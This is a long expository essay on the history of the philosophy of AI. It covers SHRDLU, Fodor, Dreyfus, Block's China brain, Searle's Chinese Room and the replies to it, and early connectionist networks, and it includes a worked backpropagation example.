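The motto is harder to apply to most thinking, because truth is rarely all that matters. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false, but it is a more sensible reply than the true statement "2 + 7 = 9". Haugeland knew of no rules that preserve good sense as logical rules preserve truth, and he half-jokingly called the missing property "nonasininity-preservation". For thinking in general, the motto was a bet that such rules existed. Like the results about logic, the motto takes the interpretation of the symbols for granted.

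### What "block" meant to SHRDLU

The most impressive program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) argued that a machine needs more than grammar to handle English. If councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors, but if the reason is "because they advocated revolution", it refers to the women. Readers work this out from what they know about councillors. Winograd therefore gave SHRDLU detailed information about one small subject, toy blocks on a table.

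Users typed commands and questions in English. The program moved simulated blocks in a scene on a display, answered the questions, and could explain why it had done something. Winograd writes that "we pretended" to be talking to a robot with a hand and an eye.

A much simplified program of this kind might store the following records:

```
(block B1)     (red B1)      (on B1 table)
(block B2)     (green B2)    (on B2 table)
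(pyramid P1)   (blue P1)     (on P1 B2)
```

Suppose the user types "Put the red block on the green block".

1. The grammar rules identify a command, "put", and two descriptions.
2. For "the red block", the program searches for a label that appears after both `block` and `red`, and finds B1. The same method yields B2 for "the green block".
3. The rule for "put" requires the lower object to have a clear top. A search for anything on B2 turns up P1.
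4. The program replaces `(on P1 B2)` with `(on P1 table)` and stores the reason for the move.
5. It replaces `(on B1 table)` with `(on B1 B2)`, and a drawing routine updates the screen.

If the user now asks why the pyramid moved, the program looks up the stored reason and prints "to clear the green block".

The program links the English word "block" to the marker `block`, the marker to the labels B1 and B2, and the labels to more records and some lines on a screen, but none of these links leads to a physical block. If a programmer replaced the marker with `G47` throughout the memory, the dictionary and the rules, the program's conversations would not change. The same records could equally well describe crates in a warehouse. By Newell and Simon's definition, B1 does designate something, because the program can use it to find and change certain records, but those records don't have the properties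 of a block, such as being red or stackable.

The detailed information that Winograd added lets the program sort out pronouns and plan ahead, which the chatbot ELIZA could not do. But that information consists of more records and procedures, and someone who doubts that `block` means anything to the machine will have the same doubt about them.

### Methodological solipsism

Fodor took SHRDLU as a model of how psychology should proceed. He describes it as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot", and remarks that all its beliefs are false, which makes no difference to how it runs. (Strictly, a belief has to be about blocks to be false about them, so this remark already grants the program the content that is in question.)

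Fodor's argument starts from what he calls the *formality condition*, which says that mental processes respond only to the form of inner representations and not to their truth or reference. If a Turing machine had sense organs that wrote reports on its tape, and a demon with a typewriter wrote the same symbols instead, the machine would take the same steps. A psychology that explains behaviour by such steps can therefore set aside what thoughts refer to and whether they are true. Fodor calls this policy *methodological solipsism*, a phrase he borrows from Putnam. Solipsism proper is the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor does not doubt that the outside world exists and proposes only that psychologists leave it out of their explanations.

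Under this policy, psychology cannot study knowing and seeing as such, because they involve more than inner form. Nobody can know something false or see something that is not there. Inner form also does not determine what a thought is about. Two men who each think "I'm ill" may have the same inner sentence and both go to bed, though each is thinking about himself and only one is right.

Fodor argues that a computer that prints "Robin Roberts won 28" in answer to a baseball question does not refer to Roberts, a pitcher, even if the programmer reads the output that way. But when Fodor thinks the same thing, he is thinking about Roberts. He acknowledges that operations on symbols cannot explain the difference, since the computer performs them too. He supposes that the explanation lies in how he and Roberts are causally placed in the world.

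Yet he thought a science of such connections was out of reach. It would need laws relating thinkers to the things they think about, and those laws would have to describe the things in the right terms. A law could not describe salt as "what Granny likes with her herring", but it might describe it as "NaCl". Psychologists would therefore have to wait for chemists to find the right description of salt, and for other scientists to do the same for everything else, which he thought would mean waiting forever.

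This seems too pessimistic. A theory of photography can explain why a picture is of one twin rather than the other without a finished science of everything people photograph. A theory of reference might be general in the same way, and Fodor himself proposed one later in the 1980s. In 1980, though, the computational theory identified thoughts by their content and explained their effects by their form. It assumed that differences in content come with differences in form, but did not explain what gives a form its content.

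### Dreyfus on know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Martin Heidegger, denied in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972, revised in 1979) that intelligence rests on symbols and rules at all. He argued that a skilled driver does not apply rules about when to change gear, and that a chess master mostly sees what to do. Beginners follow rules, and they improve by ceasing to need them. Rules also apply only in suitable circumstances. If recognising those circumstances takes another rule, and applying that rule takes yet another, the rules never end. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world in which some things already stand out as relevant.

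Dreyfus thought little of SHRDLU's success because its table of blocks contained only what Winograd had put there, so the problem of relevance hardly arose. He saw no way to build up an everyday world by adding more such tables. Roger Schank's programs answered questions about stories set in restaurants, but they could not answer whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards.

Defenders of the computational theory replied that rules need not be conscious. Haugeland mentions the possibility that intuition is just unconscious heuristics, which psychologists disputed. The endless series of rules is not a problem for a computer either, because at the lowest level its circuits change state without consulting a further rule. A machine also need not be rigid, because it can follow without fail a rule that is only usually good advice, such as "never trade your queen for a pawn".

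In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart reported an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers read out to him about once a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that he was not consciously working through the moves, though it comes from a single player and does not rule out that he was following rules unconsciously.

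The reply deals with the endless series but not with the problem of relevance. Nobody ever wrote down enough rules to cover everyday life. Today's language models can handle text about waitresses and much else, but they learned to do so by training on text, without programmers spelling out what happens in restaurants. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but he was wrong if he meant that no digital computer could learn such know-how, since the trained networks run on ordinary computers, which follow exact rules for arithmetic.

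### Block and the population of China

Block accepts, for the sake of argument, that a program could reproduce everything a person does. He imagines a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its hollow head are lights connected to the sensory nerves, buttons connected to the motor nerves and a crowd of little men. Each man carries out the instruction in one square of a machine table that describes a real person. For instance, one man's only job is to wait until a card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M.

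In the larger version, the government of China gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and one square of the table. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and the radios connect the citizens to the artificial body. For an hour, this system has the same functional organisation as the person it copies. If functionalism is true, it also has that person's mental states, including any pain. Block finds this absurd. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be the system, and concludes that functionalism attributes minds to things that lack them.

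Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating in his hypothesis that no creature that feels pain can have parts that are themselves organised to feel pain. He meant this clause to rule out swarms of bees. Block replied with a story about tiny aliens who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. A human colonist who ate and breathed matter made of these ships would consist mostly of aliens after some years, but would surely still feel pain.

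Other functionalists objected that the Chinese system would be too slow for anyone to talk to. Block answered that people might meet intelligent beings whose conversations they could follow only with time-lapse film, and that such beings would still have minds.

The better functionalist reply is to distrust the intuition. Grey tissue does not look capable of feeling pain either, and no single neuron feels anything. Block responds that people know from their own case that brains can have feelings, but have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the system winces because its builders designed it to copy humans, so its winces can be explained without supposing that it feels pain. But this only explains how the system got its organisation, and a functionalist holds that the organisation is enough for pain, however it came about.

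Scale is also a problem. Block suggests that a billion people might be enough, but a body with just 300 sensory nerve fibres, each either firing or silent, would have 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the table would need a square for each input in every state. Block says that his argument requires only that such a system be possible in principle. That may be so, but a billion people with radios could not run the system, and the sense of absurdity comes from picturing them.

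Block's example mainly concerns feeling. Someone could agree that the nation of China would not be in pain and still hold that it would have beliefs, because a causal role might be enough for belief even if it is not enough for pain.

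## 1980: the Chinese Room argument and its first replies

Block's nation of China mainly tested intuitions about feeling. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, asked about understanding. He took as his example SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, which its makers, Schank and Abelson (1975), described in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* as "capable of using scripts to understand".

### SAM and the burned hamburger

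A *script* is a stored outline of events that usually happen in the same order, such as a bus ride or a restaurant meal. Lehnert, in *What Makes SAM Run?*, an account from the Yale group that built the SAM program, calls this knowledge mundane and notes that people seldom think about it, though they use it. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), who tested script theory on human readers, imagine a story in which John eats out and later has tomato stains on his shirt, and readers can guess how the stains got there.

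A much simplified restaurant script might look like this:

```
1    customer enters, sits down, orders food F
2    waiter brings F
3a   F is good: customer eats F, tips, pays, leaves
3b   F is bad: customer leaves without eating F or paying
```

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives two sample stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions eating. For the first story, a program with this script sets F to "hamburger" and matches the burned food and unpaid bill with line 3b. That path includes no eating, so if someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program prints "no". In the other story, the large tip leads to line 3a, so it prints "yes".

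### The man in the room

Searle suggests testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. He imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules for choosing which characters to hand back. The rules identify the characters by shape alone.

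Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. They also give him stories in English with questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's.

The English stories sharpen the comparison, though retellings often leave them out. The same man answers equally well in both languages, so a reader cannot tell from the answers what he has in English and lacks in Chinese.

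Searle defines *strong AI* as the view that a machine running a program like SAM literally understands the stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He thinks the room refutes the first claim, because he could follow any program and still understand nothing, and a computer running it has nothing that he lacks. He is more careful about the second claim, admitting that he has not shown that people don't use such a program when they read English, only that nobody has given a reason to think they do.

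Some of Searle's critics said that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, saying that he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he considers his Chinese a clear case of no understanding at all, and says the computer is in the same position. Much depends on what "understand" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank explained in 1978 that he meant SAM could build a linked chain of the causes and events in a story, which it could. In 2015 Schank wrote that no computer can understand what people tell it.

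### What Searle did not conclude

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as machines that think. He also allowed that someone might build a thinking machine by copying the nervous system closely enough, or by using different materials. Martians might think with brains of another chemistry, and he left it to science to determine whether they could. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he wrote that, for all anyone knows, a thinking machine might be made from silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

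Searle grants that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything one can correctly describe as running a program, since brains fit that description too. He denies only that running the right program is enough for thinking. Strong AI, in his sense, says that any system with the right program must think, whatever it is made of. His argument therefore leaves open whether a particular computer understands for some further reason. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt relied on this point in 2002, when they conceded that Searle had refuted a "logical" version of strong AI, on which passing Turing's test guarantees understanding. But they thought he had not refuted the "empirical" hypothesis that someone could program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they believed existing programs already did.

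### The argument in numbered premises

The 1990 article, which appeared in *Scientific American*, sets out the reasoning as follows:

- **Axiom 1.** A computer program is purely formal, so it consists only of syntax.
- **Axiom 2.** People's thoughts have contents, so a human mind has semantics.
- **Axiom 3.** Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not sufficient to produce it.
- **Conclusion 1.** A program therefore does not amount to a mind and is not sufficient to produce one.

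If a program were sufficient for a mind, it would also be sufficient for mental contents, because having a mind involves having contents. A program is only syntax, so syntax would then be sufficient for semantics, which Axiom 3 rules out. Therefore a program is not sufficient for a mind, as long as "program" means the same thing throughout the argument.

Critics doubt that it does. In a parody reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The written recipe is not crumbly, but following it is a physical process that produces a crumbly cake. Likewise, as Daniel Dennett remarks, a program on a shelf cannot even add, whereas a running program is a machine whose states cause one another.

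Searle replies that real computers do have physical effects, such as giving off heat and humming, but strong AI holds that the physical features of the hardware are irrelevant. Its defenders therefore cannot appeal to those effects without giving up strong AI, he argues, and are left with abstract syntax, which causes nothing.

This leaves out a third possibility. Defenders of strong AI say that the material is irrelevant, but they can still hold that the pattern of causes matters. Gears and transistors that run the same program share such a pattern. (Searle later argued that computation exists only relative to an observer, which began a separate dispute.) Axiom 3 therefore applies to running machines only if it means that no such pattern is ever sufficient for meaning. This is a much stronger claim than saying that marks on paper have no meaning on their own.

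Searle says the Chinese Room demonstrated Axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But he adds that the axiom is true by definition at one level, and later in the article he calls it a logical truth. If it were true by definition, the Chinese Room would only illustrate it. The definitions don't establish the axiom, however. Syntax is defined without mentioning meaning, but it does not follow that syntax cannot guarantee meaning. The definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only its sides, yet every equilateral triangle has equal angles.

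The story would therefore have to prove Axiom 3, and *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer, 2009) works out what that would take. The story shows at most that one person who follows certain rules lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach the axiom, Searle needs a further premise, that if the person in the room lacks those states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer finds no argument for this premise. He imagines a world just like this one except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The story does not show that such a world is impossible, or that it is not the actual world.

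Searle could reply that in this hypothetical world syntax produces meaning only *together with the extra law*, so syntax by itself still does not. That would be literally correct, but it would do little to defend his position. If the actual world had such a law, every computer with a rich enough program would understand, and the law's role would not matter to anyone trying to build a computer that understands.

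### Chinese, chess or the stock market

In another argument for the axiom, Searle imagines that the man gets bored and treats the Chinese characters as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window treats them as stock-market predictions. Searle says that there is no limit to the readings one could give the symbols, because they have no meaning of their own.

The example makes the same point as Hofstadter's hyphens, but less strongly. Anyone can decide that a character stands for a bishop's move, but the exchanges would almost certainly not come out as legal chess, just as most readings of Haugeland's jumbled machine fail. The longer and more varied the conversation, the harder it is to find a second reading that makes sense of it all. A second reading may still be possible, though, and even a unique reading might need someone to interpret the characters. The example does show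 that the rule book does not determine what the characters are about. Something else might, such as what causes the characters or how the system uses them.

### Is the man the right one to ask?

The most common reply to Searle, known as the *systems reply*, is that the man doesn't understand the stories but the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. The man's role is like that of a computer's central processor, and nobody expects a processor or a single neuron to understand Chinese.

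Searle finds it hard to believe that adding some bits of paper to a person who does not understand Chinese could produce a system that does. His main answer is that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and go outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system would not either.

Perhaps the man would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if a program with inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

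In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Jack Copeland argues that the Chinese Room argument is logically invalid because "the man does not understand" does not entail "the system does not understand". He compares it to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, a cleaner who works there, has never done so.

The memorising version also depends on the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. In Copeland's counterexample, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. The man sees the formulas on a screen but does not understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he cannot prove himself. Searle might insist that the man can now prove them without knowing it. But then a person's sincere denial would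 not settle what he can do, and Searle relies on such a denial from the man in the room.

Copeland objects only to the inference, and his objection succeeds. He doesn't say that the system understands, and in the case of SAM he thinks it does not. Searle later answered that symbol shuffling gives the whole room no more access to meaning than it gives the man. That may be true, but it restates Axiom 3, which the story was supposed to support.

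An earlier story, Anatoly Dneprov's "The Game" (1961), relies on the same inference from parts to whole. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them knew what they were translating, and Dneprov's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. No one in the story considers whether the stadium as a whole understood the sentence.

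### The virtual mind

Marvin Minsky suggested in 1980 that a running program might create a further mind, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it could be this mind rather than the man or the man plus his paper. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room, developed this *virtual mind reply*.

Cole points out that Searle says little about the conversation. SAM answered a few questions about restaurants, but a program that passed for a person would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would describe somebody other than Searle and express that person's memories and opinions, with no influence from Searle's own. If the same program answered some questions in Chinese and others in Korean, with a different life story in each language, and each speaker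 denied knowing the other's language, no single mind could fit both descriptions. Cole infers that any minds involved would be distinct from each other and from the system that runs them both.

He also reverses Searle's intuition by imagining that each neuron in your brain is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons might find it absurd that exchanging chemicals could produce someone who understood English, but they would be wrong.

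Roger Penrose replied that a disembodied understanding could not plausibly accompany someone's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. This is another appeal to intuition. A better reason for caution is that Conan Doyle wrote down the opinions of Sherlock Holmes, which were not his own, without creating a second mind. A video-game character, one of the usual models for a virtual mind, may likewise be clever or stupid only in the sense that Holmes is. Cole's argument shows that *if* the room produces understanding, the understanding does not belong to Searle. This makes Searle's report of his own ignorance irrelevant, but it gives no reason to think that there is another mind in the room.

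### How big is the rule book?

Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by directing their attention away from what matters. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he argued that readers imagine a simple program that matches one string of squiggles with another, and see at once that it would not understand. He asks them instead to imagine a program that has to explain a joke about an Irishman with three wishes, who uses the first to get a pint of Guinness that keeps refilling and the second to ask for another. The program would need to know about wishes, drink and stereotypes, and to keep track of the conversation. Dennett thinks that readers who picture all this activity should be less sure that none of it amounts to understanding.

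Dennett also objected to the room's slowness. He held that a system that cannot keep up with a changing environment is not intelligent, however complex it is. A present-day language model with a hundred billion weights does roughly two hundred billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need over six thousand years to produce the first word or part of a word. Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett about speed, and he seems right. As Block had pointed out about the nation of China, a very slow being could still have a mind.

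The size of the program matters more. No one has ever been a small part of such a large process, let alone held all of it in memory, so no one can say with much confidence what would be "obvious" from inside it. But Dennett's argument only removes a reason for denying that the system understands. It will not persuade someone who thinks symbol shuffling is the wrong kind of process for producing understanding, however large the program is.

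### Meaning from outside, meaning from inside

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. The *robot reply* is therefore to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could find hamburgers, pick them up and learn what people call them. This reply fits the idea of wide content, as in Putnam's account of "water".

Searle observes that the reply adds causal relations with the world, which already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines the room, with himself inside it, in the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still following rules for symbols he doesn't understand.

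Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the brain's program is not by itself enough for having beliefs, but he thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have them. A connection that runs through a little man in the robot's head may be one of the wrong ones, and one wrong connection does not show that every connection is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which were right. In the same year he argued that a science of such connections was out of reach, so he was relying on something he did not expect anyone to explain.

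Searle's test also repeats the mistake that Copeland identified, because it again covers only what the man understands. If the robot destroyed a building while the man sat inside it following his rules, nobody would say that he had done it on purpose. Similarly, what the man knows about the robot's surroundings is a poor guide to what the robot knows. Accepting the robot reply means giving up strong AI as Searle defines it, but keeping most of what robot builders might want.

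William Rapaport instead looks for meaning inside the thinker. His theory of *syntactic semantics* holds that syntax of the right kind is enough for semantics. Semantics is usually understood as a relation between symbols and the things they mean, but a thinker also has internal representations of those things. If the words and these representations are all symbols in one network, then the links between them are relations among symbols, which is what syntax is.

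Rapaport's favourite example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while pumped water ran over the other. On Rapaport's account, the spelling produced one internal mark and the feel of the water another, and Keller began to understand the word when she linked them.

This is a plausible account of how a word gets its place among a person's other concepts, but it is less convincing about reference. The mark for the feel of water was related to water because water had caused it, and that causal connection is not a link between symbols. Without it, the whole network might fit some other subject matter equally well. Rapaport answers that people are no better off, since they too have only their internal representations. But what people can access does not settle what their thoughts are about. Putnam held that Oscar was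 thinking about H₂O even though he could not tell it from XYZ.

### Neurons, pipes and storms

In the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron, as that person reads a story and answers questions about it. Anyone who denies that this program understands seems to have a problem, because the same sequence of firings takes place in someone who does understand.

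Searle finds the brain simulator reply odd coming from believers in strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. In response, he imagines the man operating a system of water pipes instead of handling symbols. The system has one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man looks up which taps to turn. When he has turned all the right ones, the answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the formal structure of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

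The water-pipe example rests on different evidence from the original room, where Searle could report his own lack of understanding. No one can report what it is like to be the pipes, so the judgement depends on the feeling that waterworks do not think. Gottfried Leibniz had the same feeling early in the eighteenth century, when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as big as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. As with Block's nation, the feeling would count against brains too, since a visitor inside an enlarged brain would find only cells and chemicals.

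Gradual replacement makes the problem harder to dismiss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a patient called Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one at a time. Surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside each disabled one, and Searle controls it by radio from his room, following a program that makes it release the same chemicals at the same moments as the original. Otto goes on talking as before. The case raises the question of when, if ever, he stops understanding, and whether he would notice. Zenon Pylyshyn, who told a similar story with computer chips in 1980, suggested with some irony that on Searle's view the patient would keep speaking but gradually stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this, but he must then also accept that a person could lose all understanding without ever being able to say so.

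Searle's other argument against the brain simulator is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison shows that a simulation can lack a property of the thing it simulates, but some simulations do have the property in question. An artificial heart pumps blood, and a program that imitates a pocket calculator does actual addition. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of a thing is another thing of that kind when belonging to the kind depends only on how the parts affect one another. Rain fails this test because it has to be water. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding passes the test, and the rainstorm comparison doesn't help to answer that question.

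### The perfect robot and other people

The *combination reply* combines earlier replies by imagining a robot with a simulated human brain that behaves in every way like a person. Searle agrees that people would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind if they knew nothing more about it. If they learned that a formal program produced its behaviour, he says, they would come to see it as an ingenious dummy. He says people credit apes and dogs with minds because they cannot otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour and because the animals are made of similar stuff to humans.

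But a complete neuroscience might explain everything that a dog or a friend does in terms of cells and chemicals. If being able to explain behavior without mentioning beliefs is a reason to stop attributing them, it applies to the dog and the friend too. Searle would answer that brains are different because they are known to produce minds. His argument against the robot would then depend entirely on what it is made of, and no longer on the fact that it runs a formal program.

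The *other minds reply* is close to the one Turing gave Jefferson. People judge that others understand by how they behave, so they should judge a machine that behaves equally well in the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that they understand, not how they know it. He argues that this cannot be just computation with the right output, because the room has that without understanding.

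This is a fair point, but it assumes that the room contains no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a difficulty about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding, and it becomes puzzling that anyone has it. The puzzle is less serious than it looks, because understanding may be how animals with brains do what a machine could do by other means, just as feathers helped birds to fly although aeroplanes fly without them.

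Language models have made this reply more practical. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because a program that could hold such a conversation was science fiction, but language models can now hold one. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that these models fatally undermine Searle's argument. Their fluency alone cannot undermine it, because Searle assumed that his imaginary program was perfectly fluent. A rebuttal has to identify something in the models, or in their connections with the world, that his description of a man matching Chinese symbols leaves out.

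Asking language models whether they understand does not settle the question either. In his 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room argument, Cole reports that ChatGPT said it understood English but, when questioned further, said it lacked genuine comprehension. Cole also argues that if such systems come to use language as well as people do in every context, no test will detect "real" understanding and the notion will serve no purpose. This conclusion is too hasty, because researchers can examine how a system produces its words as well as the words themselves.

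### The causal powers of the brain

Searle bases his positive view on a fourth axiom in the 1990 article, that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. Similarly, he says, an electric car can go as fast as a petrol car only if its motor is as powerful. An artificial brain would therefore have to duplicate the brain's "specific causal powers", and running a program would not be enough.

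The comparison makes the claim true but nearly empty. An electric motor needs the same output as a petrol engine, but it doesn't need pistons. If "equal causal powers" means the power to produce a mind, then anything that produces a mind has them, and a functionalist could agree. The word "specific" suggests that Searle means a particular mechanism, such as pistons in the engine. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* he says that understanding is as likely to depend on biochemistry as photosynthesis or milk production is, and that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff". But he does not say what makes a material the right kind, so it is hard to see how he could know that these are the wrong kind.

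Searle's best example of the brain causing a mental state is thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, certain neurons fire, and the person feels thirsty. This explains what causes the feeling, but not how anything in the brain comes to be *about* water. Pylyshyn complained that Searle treated intentionality as if it were a substance the brain secretes. Margaret Boden thought the biochemistry mattered only because it allows the brain to carry information, which other materials might also do.

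Searle does not explain how brains produce understanding, but this does not damage his argument that running a program is not enough to produce it. One can know that a chemical formula on a blackboard will never make sugar without knowing how leaves do it. Without an account of how brains produce understanding, however, his theory offers no way to tell whether a given machine has the required powers. One can test for photosynthesis by checking for sugar, but Searle rules out behaviour as a test for understanding and proposes no other.

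### Consciousness or meaning?

In the 1980 paper, Searle wrote about understanding and intentionality but said little about consciousness. Thirty years later he summed up the result as showing that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The original argument does not directly support the addition of consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes. Yet Searle had linked the two almost from the start. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he told his commentators in his 1980 reply always to insist on "the first-person point of view". Dennett thought that this confused the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce *awareness* of meaning. Terry Horgan, who sided with Searle, argued in 2013 that the real moral of the room is that original meaning requires conscious experience.

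The man in the room has no sense of grasping what the characters mean, and he also could not pass a hamburger to someone who asked for one in Chinese. The second failing is an ordinary gap in his knowledge, unrelated to how anything feels. The room as a whole has the same gap, since its only connection to hamburgers is through the people who wrote the rules. The original story is therefore a reasonable argument that manipulating symbols does not by itself give them meaning, at least in programs like SAM.

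The robot fills the second gap, because it hands over a hamburger when asked and can tell a burned one from a good one. The man inside is still unaware of any of this, and perhaps nothing else in the robot is aware of it either. To conclude that the robot's symbols are not about hamburgers, Searle needs the premise that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. He holds that view, but the story of the room is not an argument for it.

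## 1986 to 1995: neural networks and the dispute over structured thought

Programmers had written every rule that SAM and SHRDLU followed. During the 1980s some psychologists and computer scientists returned to an idea Turing had sketched in 1948, a network of simple units that starts out unorganised and improves with training. The new networks learned from examples, and nobody could point to a rule or a sentence inside them. This raised the question of whether thinking needs structured symbols.

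### How a network learns from its errors

Every *unit* in a connectionist network has an *activation*, which is a number. Each connection between units has a *weight*, which is positive if the connection excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. Activation enters at the input units, usually passes through one or more layers of *hidden units*, and ends at the output units, where the experimenter reads the answer. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compares the weights to an ordinary computer's program because they determine what the network computes.

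A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. It then squeezes the sum x into an activation y between 0 and 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the formula

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which gives 0.5 when the sum is 0, and approaches 1 or 0 when the sum is far above or below it.

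Training compares the activation y of each output unit with the desired value d. The error is E = ½(y − d)², summed over all output units and examples. It is fairly easy to correct a weight that leads straight to an output unit. Weights that lead to hidden units are harder to correct, because the examples give no desired values for those units. *Backpropagation* starts from the output layer and works backwards, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error.

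Suppose a network has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input and the desired output are both 1. The weight from the input unit to the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 1.

1. The hidden unit's sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so its activation is 0.622.
2. The output unit's sum is 1 × 0.622 = 0.622, so its activation is 0.651. The error is ½(0.651 − 1)² = 0.061.
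3. The effect of the output unit's sum on the error is (y − d) × y(1 − y) = −0.349 × 0.227 = −0.079. (The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the squeezing formula.)
4. The effect of the second weight on the error is −0.079 × 0.622 = −0.049.
5. To get the effect of the first weight, one carries −0.079 back through the second weight, then multiplies by the slope at the hidden unit and by the input: −0.079 × 1 × 0.235 × 1 = −0.019.
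6. One subtracts each effect from its weight, here with a step size of 1. The second weight becomes 1.049 and the first 0.519.

With the new weights, the output is 0.659 and the error is 0.058. A real training run adjusts all the weights in this way hundreds or thousands of times.

In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, reads the same in both directions. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. A network with two hidden units learned it after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Matching positions on the left and right had acquired weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled out and left both hidden units off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different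 total that only its mirror image could cancel.

Nobody had designed this solution. But Rumelhart and colleagues did not offer backpropagation as a theory of how brains learn. It uses the connections in reverse, and neuroscientists had found nothing like that in the brain.

### Two families and 104 facts

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. In a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Earlier researchers had usually chosen the patterns themselves, but in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network that developed its own.

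He used two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. He drew 104 facts from them using twelve relationships, such as mother and nephew. The network received a person and a relationship and had to complete the fact. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it had to turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

Each person had one input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. But the 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another six. Two more hidden layers led to 24 output units, one for each person.

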